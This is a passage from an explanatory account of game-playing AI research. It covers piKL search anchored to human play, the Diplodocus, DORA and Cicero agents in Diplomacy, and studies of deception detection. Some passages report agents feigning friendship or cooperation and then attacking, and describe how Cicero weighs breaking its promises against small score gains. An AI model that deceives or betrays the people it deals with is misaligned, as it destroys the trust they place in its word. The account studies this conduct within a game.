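If strong players look ahead before they move, adding search to an imitation model should make it both stronger and better at predicting their moves. Jacob and colleagues tested this first in chess, using the Maia models as anchors. Players take turns in chess, so the researchers could use Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores promising sequences of moves. Earlier work had shown that this method already behaves as if it penalized departures from the model's initial probabilities, with one of its settings controlling the strength of the penalty, as λ does.

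With only 50 simulated lines of play per move, search raised the share of correctly predicted moves for players rated in the 1900s from 53.2% with imitation alone to 54.3%. The gain was 0.5 percentage points for players rated in the 1500s and 0.2 for those in the 1100s. Weakening the penalty too far lowered the share for the strongest group to 52.4%, below that of imitation alone.

The 1.1-point improvement in prediction is small, but search also made the model much stronger. At the setting that predicted best, the version with search scored 88% in 1,000 games against the same model without it. The improvement in prediction was larger when players had more time to think. For players rated in the 1900s, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. The second figure is uncertain by about half a point, but the difference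 supports the idea that search captures some of the calculation people do.

The results in Go were similar. Search raised the model's accuracy in predicting professional moves from 57.8% to 58.5%, and the model with search won about 88% of games against the model without it.

The researchers also tried the formula τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) in Hanabi, where partners share a score of up to 25 points. The imitation policy predicted 63.6% of human moves but averaged only 8.8 points when playing with a copy of itself. Search without a penalty averaged 20.2 points but predicted only 25.3% of moves. With λ at 0.5, the agents improved on both results, averaging 23.1 points and predicting 56.0% of moves. With λ at 10, they predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did but scored higher, averaging 15.2 points. These values of λ are much higher than in Diplomacy because Hanabi's scores are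 on a larger scale.

### Tests in Diplomacy

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues measured how well piKL-HedgeBot predicted human play on 226 human games held out of training. They measured its strength by playing one piKL-HedgeBot against six copies of its own imitation policy, in 700 games per setting. They also put each version into the mixed pool of eight agents in which piKL-HedgeBot had the highest average score.

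| Agent | Against six imitation agents | In a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 31.7% |

With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored more than 1.4 times as much as another copy of that policy would have. This was also true of players at different skill levels. With λ at 0.001, it outscored both kinds of search without a penalty, Hedge and regret matching, and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately than they did.

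One likely reason the penalty on the choice of moves makes the agent stronger is that the search also uses it to predict the other players. Without it, the agent prepares for opponents who pick the best reply from the whole list, but the six imitation agents follow human habits. The results in the mixed pool support this explanation, since several of its members did not play like humans and the advantage over Hedge was much smaller there, at 1.2 points. That is little more than the margin of error, while the six-point advantage against imitation agents is harder to attribute to chance.

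Search improved prediction in chess and Go, but Jacob and colleagues write that piKL did not clearly predict human moves better than imitation alone in Diplomacy. In Hanabi, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues later cite this work for the claim that piKL models strong players better than imitation in all four games. For Diplomacy, the results support the narrower claim that planning can make an agent considerably stronger without making it worse at predicting people.

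The difference from chess may be due to less accurate evaluations. The Diplomacy agent looked only one turn ahead and relied on a value function trained on a limited number of human games. Errors in its estimates would cancel some of the benefit of modeling how people plan. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Different anchor strengths for different players

The table also shows that λ = 0.1, which predicted people as well as imitation did, scored less than half as much in the mixed pool as λ = 0.001. An agent that uses one λ for every player, including itself, must therefore either overestimate how well the others will play or play too weakly itself.

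Bakhtin and colleagues resolved this with distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), which they developed for Diplodocus. In each iteration of the search, every player draws a value of λ from a probability distribution and uses the policy for that value. Each λ can be read as a type of player. A player with a high λ mostly sticks to human play, while one with a low λ mostly looks for the best move. No player knows the others' types, so each policy has to work against the whole range of types.

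Cicero's distribution over λ has six equally likely values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the two-action example, these six types would choose B with probabilities from nearly 100% down to 11%, averaging 47%. A single λ of 0.01 gives almost the same prediction, 45%.

The two methods differ much more when a popular action is a serious mistake. Suppose people still choose A 90% of the time, but B is now worth ten percentage points more than A. With λ fixed at 0.01, the predicted probability of A falls to 0.04%, so the agent would practically ignore A. The mix of types still gives A a probability of 31%, because players with high values of λ would continue to choose it. An agent that plans with the mix will therefore prepare for both actions.

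The agent can choose its orders using a λ that differs from the average of this mix, and the other players don't know which λ it uses. Diplodocus modeled all players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn. In effect, it assumed that people partly follow their habits and then looked for a strong reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues place this method between three simpler approaches. If the agent gives everyone, including itself, a very high λ, it only imitates. If it gives everyone a λ of zero, it computes an equilibrium among players with no human habits. If it gives the others a very high λ and itself a λ of zero, it plays the best response to pure imitation.

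The last of these relies too heavily on the imitation model's predictions, although it seems well suited to playing against people. People are less likely to make very bad moves than the model predicts, so an agent that counts on those moves can play badly. For example, Gray and colleagues built BRBot as a best response to their blueprint. It averaged 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, well above SearchBot's 52.7%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots.

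Cicero follows the same principle as Diplodocus, although it runs the search separately with each of the other players so that it can take their private conversations into account. Once it has predicted their orders, it chooses the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

In the two-action example, Cicero chooses B only if it is worth at least 0.0066 more than A, or about two thirds of a percentage point. An action that people choose once in a thousand times would need an advantage of about two percentage points over A. Cicero's anchor policy also depends on the conversation, so when several options have similar values, even this small λ makes Cicero favor orders that fit what the players have discussed.

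Cicero strengthens the penalty in two situations. On the first turn, it multiplies every λ by ten so that the openings it expects and plays are as varied as those of humans. It also raises λ in positions where the likely outcomes differ widely. If their standard deviation is 0.10 instead of the 0.05 typical at the start of a game, λ roughly doubles. Bakhtin and colleagues say they made the second adjustment because they had informally observed that people may pay less attention to a given difference in value when much more is at stake. They do not report testing whether it improved the predictions.

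DiL-piKL's advantage also depends on the value function it uses. When Bakhtin and colleagues used it with policy and value models trained only on human games, it did little or no better than Hedge in a population of other agents. It did much better than Hedge with models that had also learned through self-play with DiL-piKL.

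## Learning what positions are worth without losing human conventions

Cicero's planner looks only one turn ahead, so it relies on the value function to account for the rest of the game. If the function rates a position two percentage points too high, the planner will usually choose moves that lead to it, because a λ of 0.003 is too small to prevent this. Records of human games worked well for predicting moves but poorly for estimating the value of positions.

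### Why human results are not enough

An imitation model learns from every set of orders in the game records, but a value function trained on the same games learns only from the final scores. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown and colleagues count only about 100,000 final outcomes, and each is an extremely noisy signal about any earlier position. For example, a French player might build a strong position in 1903 and lose it two years later through a careless order, so the record would pair the strong position with a bad score.

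If final scores from a given position had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, estimating the average score with a standard error of one point would take 400 games from that position. After the opening, hardly any position occurs twice. A neural network helps by pooling similar positions, but all the positions in one game share the same outcome, so they are not independent evidence.

Human-like mistakes also distort the values of positions that need accurate play. One example is a stalemate line, a set of provinces that a player can defend indefinitely with the right orders. An imitation model will eventually get an order wrong, so a value function based on its play will rate the line too low. Bakhtin and colleagues make this point in their paper on Diplodocus.

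The extra feedback came from the rules of the game. A program can work out exactly what position follows from any set of orders, and at the end it can count the supply centers and compute the scores without a human judge. It can therefore generate as many games as the hardware allows. But the rules contain no information about which orders people would write, so self-play without human data goes wrong.

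### DORA: self-play from scratch

DORA learned no-press Diplomacy starting from random networks. On each turn of a simulated game, one network proposed candidate orders for every player, and a search based on regret matching looked for an equilibrium among them. A value network then learned from the result. Leaving out some details, its update was

V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·Σ σ(a)·V(f(s, a)),

where σ(a) is the probability that the search gives to the players' combined orders a, f(s, a) is the position those orders lead to, and α is the learning rate. If the current estimate for France is 20%, the next positions average 26% and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 20.6%. When a game ends, the actual score takes the place of an estimate, and over many games this information works its way back to earlier positions. Each update averages over several possible next positions, so it is less noisy than the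 outcome of a single game.

DORA also had to discover good orders without human examples. In one test game, a French army in Tyrolia looked safe, but two of Austria's more than four million possible sets of orders would dislodge it, and random sampling was very unlikely to find either. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had DORA take promising sets of orders and change the orders of a few neighboring units. In a two-player version of the game, this raised its rating by about 100 Elo points, while adding random sets of orders raised it by about 30.

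The two-player version pits France against Austria on the full map. It is zero-sum, so the guarantee for self-play holds. Five strong players, including the top-ranked player of this version on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Adjusted for luck in DORA's random choices, its overall average was 78%. DORA was better than the best humans, but it was still far from a true equilibrium, because the researchers could train an opponent that won about 90% of its games against it.

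In the seven-player game, the researchers tested DORA by putting one copy of an agent among six copies of another:

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The first two rows could mean that DORA was the stronger player but had trouble when outnumbered. The last two rows are harder to explain that way, because those two agents were trained by the same method from different random starting points, and each did badly among copies of the other. Most likely, each run settled on its own conventions for who supports whom and where to attack.

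People were also unfamiliar partners for DORA. In a tournament with human players, a retrained version averaged a score of 13% (with a standard error of three points) and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An even share among seven players is about 14%, so the method that beat the best humans in the two-player game produced a roughly average player in the seven-player game.

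Three expert players later reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played them. One noted that DORA, playing France, attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally. In another game, DORA was Turkey and repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. The same expert thought DORA failed to allow for vindictiveness. DORA had trained against copies of itself, which presumably had no reason to hold grudges, so it would have had little experience of players who did.

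### Starting from human play does not prevent drift

An obvious remedy is to begin self-play with networks trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues tried two versions, one in which the network that proposed moves in the training games kept learning, and another in which the original imitation model proposed them throughout. The table gives the scores of one such agent against six SearchBots.

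| Training updates | Proposals keep changing | Proposals stay human |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Not reported | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| 300,000 | 18.6% | 28.4% |

An agent with the same network design and search but no self-play scored 13.9%, so self-play improved the score a lot at first, but further training reduced the gain. The standard errors are about two points, so the small drop in the middle column could be due to chance, but the drop of about eight points in the last column probably isn't. Scores against six copies of DipNet fell in the same way.

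Training starts from human play, but each update moves the networks toward whatever works against the current copies, and nothing pulls them back. If the copies begin to favor an unusual way of cooperating, the next training games will contain more of it, and the value network will learn what positions are worth among players who cooperate that way. Keeping the proposed moves human-like slows this drift by limiting which moves can be chosen. But the search, like SearchBot's, has no penalty for departing from human play, so a rare move can still become standard.

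Stopping training early partly solves the problem, since the shortest training gave the best result in the table. However, the researchers could tell when to stop only by testing against human-like agents, and stopping then gives up any tactics the agent might have learned from further training.

Bakhtin and colleagues confirmed the drift more directly in their work on Diplodocus by testing how often each agent's most likely order matched the human's in about 630 games held out of training. Agents without a penalty moved further from human play as training went on, even when they had started from human data. An agent trained with a penalty continued to match human orders at a high rate while its score improved.

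### Self-play with a fixed anchor

The method that trained Diplodocus is called RL-DiL-piKL. It keeps DORA's basic training loop but puts the human penalty inside it:

1. The researchers train policy and value networks on human games. They keep one copy of the policy unchanged as the anchor, and self-play improves the other networks.
2. On each turn of a simulated game, the current policy network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
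3. DiL-piKL searches among these proposals for 256 iterations. It scores the resulting positions with the current value network and penalizes every player for departing from the anchor.
4. The program stores the policies that the search found, together with its estimate of each player's expected score.
5. It picks a λ at random from the distribution, plays orders from the policy for that λ, and uses the rules to work out the next position. It also plays an occasional random choice from the candidates to keep exploring.
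6. Other processes train the policy network to predict the stored policies and the value network to predict the stored scores. The next simulated games use the updated networks.

The anchor never changes, so the penalty stays equally strong throughout training. The value network learns what positions are worth when players mostly follow human habits but make fewer serious mistakes than an imitation model. Picking λ at random in step 5 also exposes the networks to positions from both habitual and more calculated play. The researchers found that, with this variety, they no longer needed DORA's special search for new orders.

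Diplodocus has two versions. Diplodocus-High used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. BRBot, a comparison agent trained with the same procedure, is different from the earlier agent of that name. In each of its training games, one player had no penalty while the other six followed the imitation policy. BRBot therefore learned an approximate best response to pure imitation.

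In games among programs, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The better of the two agents that started from human data without a penalty averaged 20%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, all with standard errors of about one point. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty itself helped, because two of the other agents had the same human start. But five of the eight programs in the pool also planned with DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus, so games with people were a more independent test.

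### The 200-game tournament

The tournament had 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six humans and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. The players were anonymous, and the humans knew that every game included an AI but not which player it was.

Turns lasted five minutes. From 1909 to 1912, each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of the year, and the chance rose to 40% in 1913, so nobody could plan a last-minute attack around a known final turn. The researchers paid people by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion. The contractor running the tournament ended some of the first 80 or so games earlier than it should have under the rules.

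In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown, one of the researchers, recalled that players tried to identify the bot so that they could eliminate it, but had a lot of trouble telling which player it was. An agent with obviously inhuman habits would have been easier to find and target, in addition to failing to coordinate.

| Participant | Elo rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
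|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

The Elo ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. It adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for the power each participant played, since France, for example, did better than England. Two people had higher average scores than Diplodocus, but one (35%) played only two games and the other (29%) played only one. The human in fifth place, who averaged 22% over 57 games, is a better comparison.

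Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly separate it from BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by four points, which is less than the standard error of that difference, nearly six points. Its lead over DORA was 14 points with a standard error of five, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The tournament is therefore good evidence that human data in training helped the agents play with people. It is weaker evidence about the best way to use that data, because BRBot also trained against a model of human play. It also did not include an agent that had started from human data and then trained without a penalty. The evidence for both of these comparisons comes from games among programs.

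All three expert reviewers named a version of Diplodocus, rather than BRBot, as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. One complained that BRBot kept signaling friendship to every other power, which made the signals uninformative, and still attacked when it had an opportunity. Such signals may have worked on the imitation agents BRBot trained against.

Two of the three experts rated Diplodocus-Low very highly, while the third called it "very weak" and preferred Diplodocus-High. Each had seen a different set of seven games per agent, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the games. The experts also criticized Diplodocus-High for often pursuing an alliance after the other player had declined it.

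### How Diplodocus played

Even with the penalty, Diplodocus did not play like a typical person. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. Zijlstra remembered that Diplodocus played Germany mainly as a naval power early in the game. People playing Germany usually build armies, because fleets can't protect the country's western border. Diplodocus used its fleets to attack Scandinavia and relied on France not to invade. Most French players left it alone because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat.

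Diplodocus also gave up territory that people would fight for. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, and with it any chance of building new units, to push into areas that were easier to defend. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

In another game, Diplodocus was Italy and Zijlstra was Austria. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center early, which people would normally take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that needed no help, which Zijlstra read as an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra began to work with Italy and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The signals worked because they followed a convention Zijlstra recognized. Training an agent to keep human conventions makes it easier to understand without making it a reliable ally.

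These are one insider's memories from a collection of surprising cases, so they don't show how often Diplodocus played this way. They fit the very low λ of 0.0001 that Diplodocus used for its own orders after the first turn. At that level, a move that people make 0.1% of the time needs an advantage of less than a tenth of a percentage point to become more likely than one they make 90% of the time. The anchor influenced how Diplodocus expected others to play, and the values it learned, much more than it influenced Diplodocus's own choice of moves.

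Zijlstra has since adopted some of these ideas, such as heading for Scandinavia or Iberia when under attack instead of defending home centers. Zijlstra suspects that the full German opening would raise an experienced player's average score, but still avoids it because it risks losing games that would otherwise go well. Diplodocus, by contrast, was trained to maximize its expected score, so a gamble between 0% and 60% was worth slightly more than a certain 29%.

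### Deals struck in unseen talks

To estimate what a position is worth, Cicero had to account for private negotiation, because two players who have talked often make matching moves. Simulating the conversations in every training game would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. But Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the Cicero paper that the human game records already contain the results of such conversations, in the form of coordinated orders. A model of all players' orders together can learn these patterns without using any messages.

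Suppose a French army in Ruhr can attack Belgium or Holland, and an English fleet in the North Sea can support either attack. Both provinces have a defender, so the attack fails without support. These invented figures show how often people choose each combination:

| | England supports Belgium | England supports Holland |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks Belgium | 45% | 5% |
| France attacks Holland | 5% | 45% |

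Each player chooses Belgium half the time. A model that predicts their choices separately would give every combination a probability of 25%, so the support would match the attack only half the time, compared with 90% in the records. A value function trained on the separate predictions would underrate the position for France and overrate it for the defender.

Cicero's developers therefore anchored self-play to the joint distribution of all seven players' orders. They called the method Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL. It gives a complete set of orders for all players, a, a probability of

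π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability of that combination in human play and Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from their own orders. If the players' choices were independent in the human data, this would be the same as ordinary piKL.

There are far too many combinations to calculate these probabilities directly. Brown and colleagues describe a cheaper approximation called correlated best response, which works as follows on each turn:

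1. For each of a player's options, the program estimates the expected score. It draws the other players' orders from the current policy network, given that option, so the estimate takes likely deals into account.
2. It raises or lowers the human probability of each option according to its value, as piKL does, and draws orders for each player separately.
3. It weights each resulting combination by how much more often people choose those orders together than independent choices would predict.
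4. It draws 100 combinations according to these weights and trains the policy network to make them slightly more likely.

In the example, if all the options have equal value, step 2 produces each combination 25% of the time. A matching pair gets a weight of 0.45/0.25, or 1.8, and a mismatched pair gets 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The weights restore the original 90% rate of matching. On each turn, the program takes one small step toward the improved policy instead of running a full search, spreading the calculation over the whole of training. It uses a λ of 0.03 and keeps the joint anchor fixed.

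The researchers compared four training methods in simulated games to see whether this improved the value function. In the first test, the opponents were six imitation agents that drew their orders jointly, so they could coordinate. In the second, the opponents were search agents that each chose orders independently.

| Source of the value function | Against coordinating agents | Against independent agents |
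|---|---|---|
| Imitation, players modeled separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, players modeled jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play as used for Diplodocus | 47% | 26% |
| Correlated best response, as used for Cicero | 55% | 22% |

Against coordinating opponents, Cicero's method gained eight points over the Diplodocus method, which was hardly better there than imitation. Against independent opponents, Cicero's method did worse, with 22% compared with 26% for the Diplodocus method (all standard errors are about one point). Brown and colleagues expected this result, since a value function that assumes coordination will misjudge positions when nobody coordinates. No value function is best against every kind of opponent, because a position's value depends on how the other players will play from there.

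League players negotiate, so the first test resembles Cicero's actual task more closely. But it also favored Cicero's method, because the opponents drew their orders from a joint model of human play, and a model of that kind was the anchor in training. The researchers write that running many such tests with people would have been impractical. In simulated games, Cicero scored higher when it used the self-play value function than when it used one trained only on human games.

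Brown and colleagues also tested the policy network from this training without search. Playing alone against six coordinating imitation agents, it averaged 20% of the score, compared with 13% for an imitation policy. They then had each policy control six players against a single agent that combined imitation with search. The six players together scored 47% when an imitation policy chose their orders separately, 52% when it chose them jointly, and 54% with Cicero's policy. Coordination alone therefore added about five points to the group's score. The further two points from self-play could be due to chance. Against Cicero's policy, the lone search agent still took 46% of the score.

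The value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but not messages. It gives the same values to two positions with the same board and recent orders, even if France has just promised to leave Germany alone in one and threatened to invade in the other. Cicero therefore has to account for the conversation when it predicts what each player will do next.

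## Predicting the other players from the board and the conversation

The value function does not take messages as input, so conversations affect Cicero's planning only through the anchor policies, which Cicero updates whenever it sends or receives a message.

### From messages to candidate orders

The imitation model behind these policies is a language model that outputs orders instead of messages. Bakhtin and colleagues further trained a network they had already trained on Diplomacy conversations, this time to predict the orders players submitted at the end of the turn. Its input is text listing the messages so far, the units and centers on the board, recent orders, votes for a draw, the game settings and the player's skill group, and its output is a list of orders that runs through the next movement turn.

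The model makes all its predictions from one player's point of view. If Cicero is playing England, the model uses England's conversations to predict Austria's orders, without access to what Austria and Italy have told each other. The researchers trained it to predict all seven players' orders this way, so it learned how much one player's conversations reveal about everyone else.

Cicero draws 30 sets of orders for each player from the imitation model. Drawing more would be slow, and the model would still miss some unusual but strong moves that came out of self-play. Cicero therefore also draws up to 1,024 sets from the self-play policy, which is much faster because it ignores messages. It takes the 30 that this policy rates most likely and has the imitation model rate them too. From the combined 60, it keeps the 35 that the imitation model rates highest. These 35 sets and their relative probabilities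 are the player's anchor policy for the rest of the planning.

Cicero keeps a move suggested by self-play as a candidate only if the imitation model assigns it a high enough probability given the conversation. This filter could remove a strong surprise attack, which Cicero would then neither play nor prepare for.

### One private conversation at a time

Diplodocus computed all seven players' policies in a single search. That method would mispredict players when they can talk privately. Suppose Cicero is Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria. The discussion would make the move more likely in Italy's anchor policy, and the search would adjust France's policy as if France had overheard the discussion. Cicero would then undervalue secret plans, because it would predict that their targets would prepare for them.

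Cicero instead runs DiL-piKL six times, once with each of the other players. In the run with Austria, the anchor policies for both players come from the conversation between Italy and Austria. Each of the 256 iterations works as follows:

1. Italy and Austria each draw an anchor strength λ from the six possible values and then draw orders from their policy for that λ.
2. The self-play policy draws orders for the other five players together, given the orders from step 1.
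3. The program scores the resulting position for Italy and Austria and updates both players' policies, as in the no-press search.

Cicero uses Austria's policy from this run to predict what Austria will do. Italy's policy in the run represents what Austria can expect from Italy. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes this as predicting what other players think the agent will do. Cicero can therefore allow for other players doubting its promises. If Italy has promised peace but would gain a lot by attacking, Cicero predicts that Austria will partly prepare for an attack.

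### Deals among the other players

The six runs produce six separate predictions, but the other players also make deals with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of Germany agreeing to support a French move to either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't determine which destination they chose, but it should predict that the move and the support will match.

To restore such matches, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the six separate predictions and gives each combination a a weight of

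w(a) = π(a) / [π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(a₆)],

where π is the self-play policy. As in the self-play training, combinations that fit a likely deal count for more.

Suppose France has told Cicero that it is heading for Ruhr, so Cicero gives that move 80% and Munich 20%. Germany has revealed nothing, so Cicero gives support for each target 50%. If the self-play policy gives each target 50% but expects the move and the support to match 90% of the time, the weights change the prediction like this:

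| France moves to | Germany supports | Separate predictions | Weight | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

The chance that Germany supports Ruhr has risen from 50% to 74%, although Germany has told Cicero nothing. France's message improves the prediction for Germany because France and Germany have probably talked to each other. Cicero does not have to assume that Germany knows what France told Cicero.

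But the weights do not depend on messages. If France tells Cicero that its talks with Germany have broken down, the separate predictions may change, but the weights will still favor matching orders as much as before. The sample is also small compared with the number of possible combinations, which is about 1.8 billion for six players with 35 candidates each.

### Choosing Cicero's own orders

Cicero then picks the set of orders a with the highest value of u(a) + 0.003·log τ(a), where u(a) is the expected score of a against the reweighted sample and τ is Cicero's own anchor policy.

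Suppose Cicero, as Italy, has agreed to support Austria. After this conversation, the anchor policy assigns a 90% probability to supporting Austria and 10% to attacking Trieste, an Austrian home center. These are the same odds as in the earlier two-action example, so Cicero attacks only if attacking raises its expected score by at least 0.0066, or about two thirds of a percentage point. If supporting is worth 21.0%, Cicero supports Austria when attacking is worth 21.5% but attacks when it is worth 22.0%.

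An anchor of 99% to 1% would raise the threshold to about 1.4 percentage points, so even a very clear agreement cannot hold Cicero to a plan that looks much worse.

Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately gave the conversation less influence over Cicero's own orders than over its predictions. Cicero's own λ is close to the second lowest of the six values in the pairwise runs. This low value lets Cicero choose a different move when the one a person in its position would probably make is a mistake.

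The second term measures what people tend to do after such a conversation, not whether Cicero made a promise. If people often break a certain kind of promise, the anchor policy will reflect this, and Cicero will lose little by breaking that kind too.

### How a reply changes the plan

Cicero's league games allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, so planning had to be fast. The researchers used a separate machine for each of the six conversations and another to update the orders, which let Cicero respond to most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. A new message interrupted only the conversation it belonged to, because interrupting all of them could have kept Cicero from ever finishing a message during a busy turn. As a result, Cicero's messages could be slightly out of date when other players had just told it something new.

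Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of a reply with a game in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England. Both would benefit from stopping. Cicero asks, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and suggests that England focus on Russia while France focuses on Italy. The researchers then tried three different replies:

| England's reply | What planning finds | Cicero's orders |
|---|---|---|
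| England will leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea, with a probability of 85% | The fleet goes back, and the armies begin to leave the coast |
| England refuses because it can't trust France | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | The fleet attacks Edinburgh, and the armies stay to defend the coast |
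| England will leave the Channel if the French armies leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make France too vulnerable | The fleet goes back to the North Atlantic, but the armies stay |

The board is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the reply. Although the third reply also begins with "Yes!", Cicero rejects the part of the proposal that would leave its territory open to attack. It still pulls back its fleet, which is useful if the fighting stops.

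The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method. For a broader measure, they compared the orders Cicero submitted in its league games with those it would have submitted at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how often Cicero and another player supported each other's moves and the supported move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's final orders and 2.1 times with its initial ones. The figure was 1.6 for orders from Diplodocus-High, which does not use messages, and 3.5 for the human players.

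The other players' orders in this comparison are the ones they chose after talking to Cicero, so the difference between 2.1 and 2.6 reflects only what Cicero gained by changing its own orders, not the whole effect of the talks. Even with the talks, Cicero coordinated less than people did.

### Discounting promises without a lie detector

Cicero never classifies a message as true or false. A promise makes the promised orders more likely in the speaker's anchor policy, and planning then checks whether the speaker would benefit from carrying them out. For example, suppose Austria promises to leave Italy alone, and the anchor policy gives Austria a 90% chance of keeping the promise. With Cicero's six values of λ, and with the other players' policies held fixed, the prediction depends on Austria's incentives as follows:

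| Austria's gain from breaking the promise | Predicted chance that Austria breaks it |
|---|---|
| −2 points | 4% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 points | 47% |
| 5 points | 60% |
| 10 points | 69% |

Cicero relies on the promise most when keeping it is in Austria's interest. Even when breaking it would gain Austria ten points, Cicero still gives the promise some weight because it allows for a mix of player types. The same check protects Cicero's own orders against the false-thanks trick, because a misleading message can change the anchor policy but not the value of a bad move.

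Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function to build an explicit lie detector. Their program extracts the orders that a sender requests and promises, and then calculates three quantities:

- **Bait** is how much the recipient would gain by going along with the proposal if the sender kept the promise.
- **Switch** is how much the recipient would lose if they went along and the sender broke the promise.
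- **Edge** is how much the sender, while following a different plan, would gain if the recipient went along.

A classifier combines these with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from human games. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The classifier flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Cicero's value function therefore seems to contain useful information about deception, although 20 flagged messages is a small sample. On a larger set of games, where reviewers compared promises with the senders' final orders, 73% of the flagged messages were deceptive.

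The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of those contained no proposal about specific orders that the program could extract. Players also lie by pretending to be loyal or inventing excuses. Such lies are a problem for Cicero too, because it can use planning to check whether an order makes sense for the speaker but not whether an excuse is true.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried a simpler method. A language model compared the orders a sender promised with the orders Cicero's policy predicted for that sender without seeing any messages. The method flagged a message if at least half of the orders differed, but only 15% of the flagged messages were lies. Players usually have several reasonable options, so an unexpected promise is weak evidence of dishonesty. Cicero's planning avoids this problem by giving weight to every option that would serve the speaker well.

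Cicero also seems harder to persuade than people are. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero and recorded the orders each player planned before the talks. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient hadn't planned the suggested order but then submitted it. People's suggestions succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people and 8.6% with Cicero. Skepticism about bad proposals may explain part of the gap, but Cicero was also the stronger player and may have had less to gain from advice.

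### No long-term model of trust

Cicero's planner looks only one turn ahead. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it models only how conversations affect the current turn's orders, not how they affect relationships over the rest of the game.

The value function does not take promises into account, which matters most when Cicero could gain by breaking one. Suppose Cicero is playing Italy, and the value function estimates that attacking Trieste is worth two percentage points. The estimate can allow for Austria fighting back, because the attack changes the board, but it is the same whether or not Italy had promised peace. If Austria feels betrayed, refuses to work with Italy again and warns the other players, Italy might lose five points. Cicero would still attack, because two points is well above the threshold of 0.0066 (0.66 points). That threshold gives Cicero some reason to keep its word,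 but it does not rise with the importance of the ally or the number of turns left.

On the next turn, the imitation model can use Austria's angry messages to predict less cooperation. Cicero can therefore adjust after a relationship is damaged, but it does not account for the damage when deciding whether to attack.

Cicero also keeps no record of which players have broken promises. The imitation model may pick up signs of dishonesty from earlier messages and orders, but its input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which can cut off the beginning of a long game. The distribution over λ is the same for every player, so Cicero does not switch to a model that predicts more deception from someone who has lied repeatedly.

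People may have taken advantage of this. In the 24 games, they marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it held no grudges. But the players knew they were facing an AI and could often tell which players it controlled, so some may have felt freer to lie to it just because it was a program.

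## Turning a plan into messages

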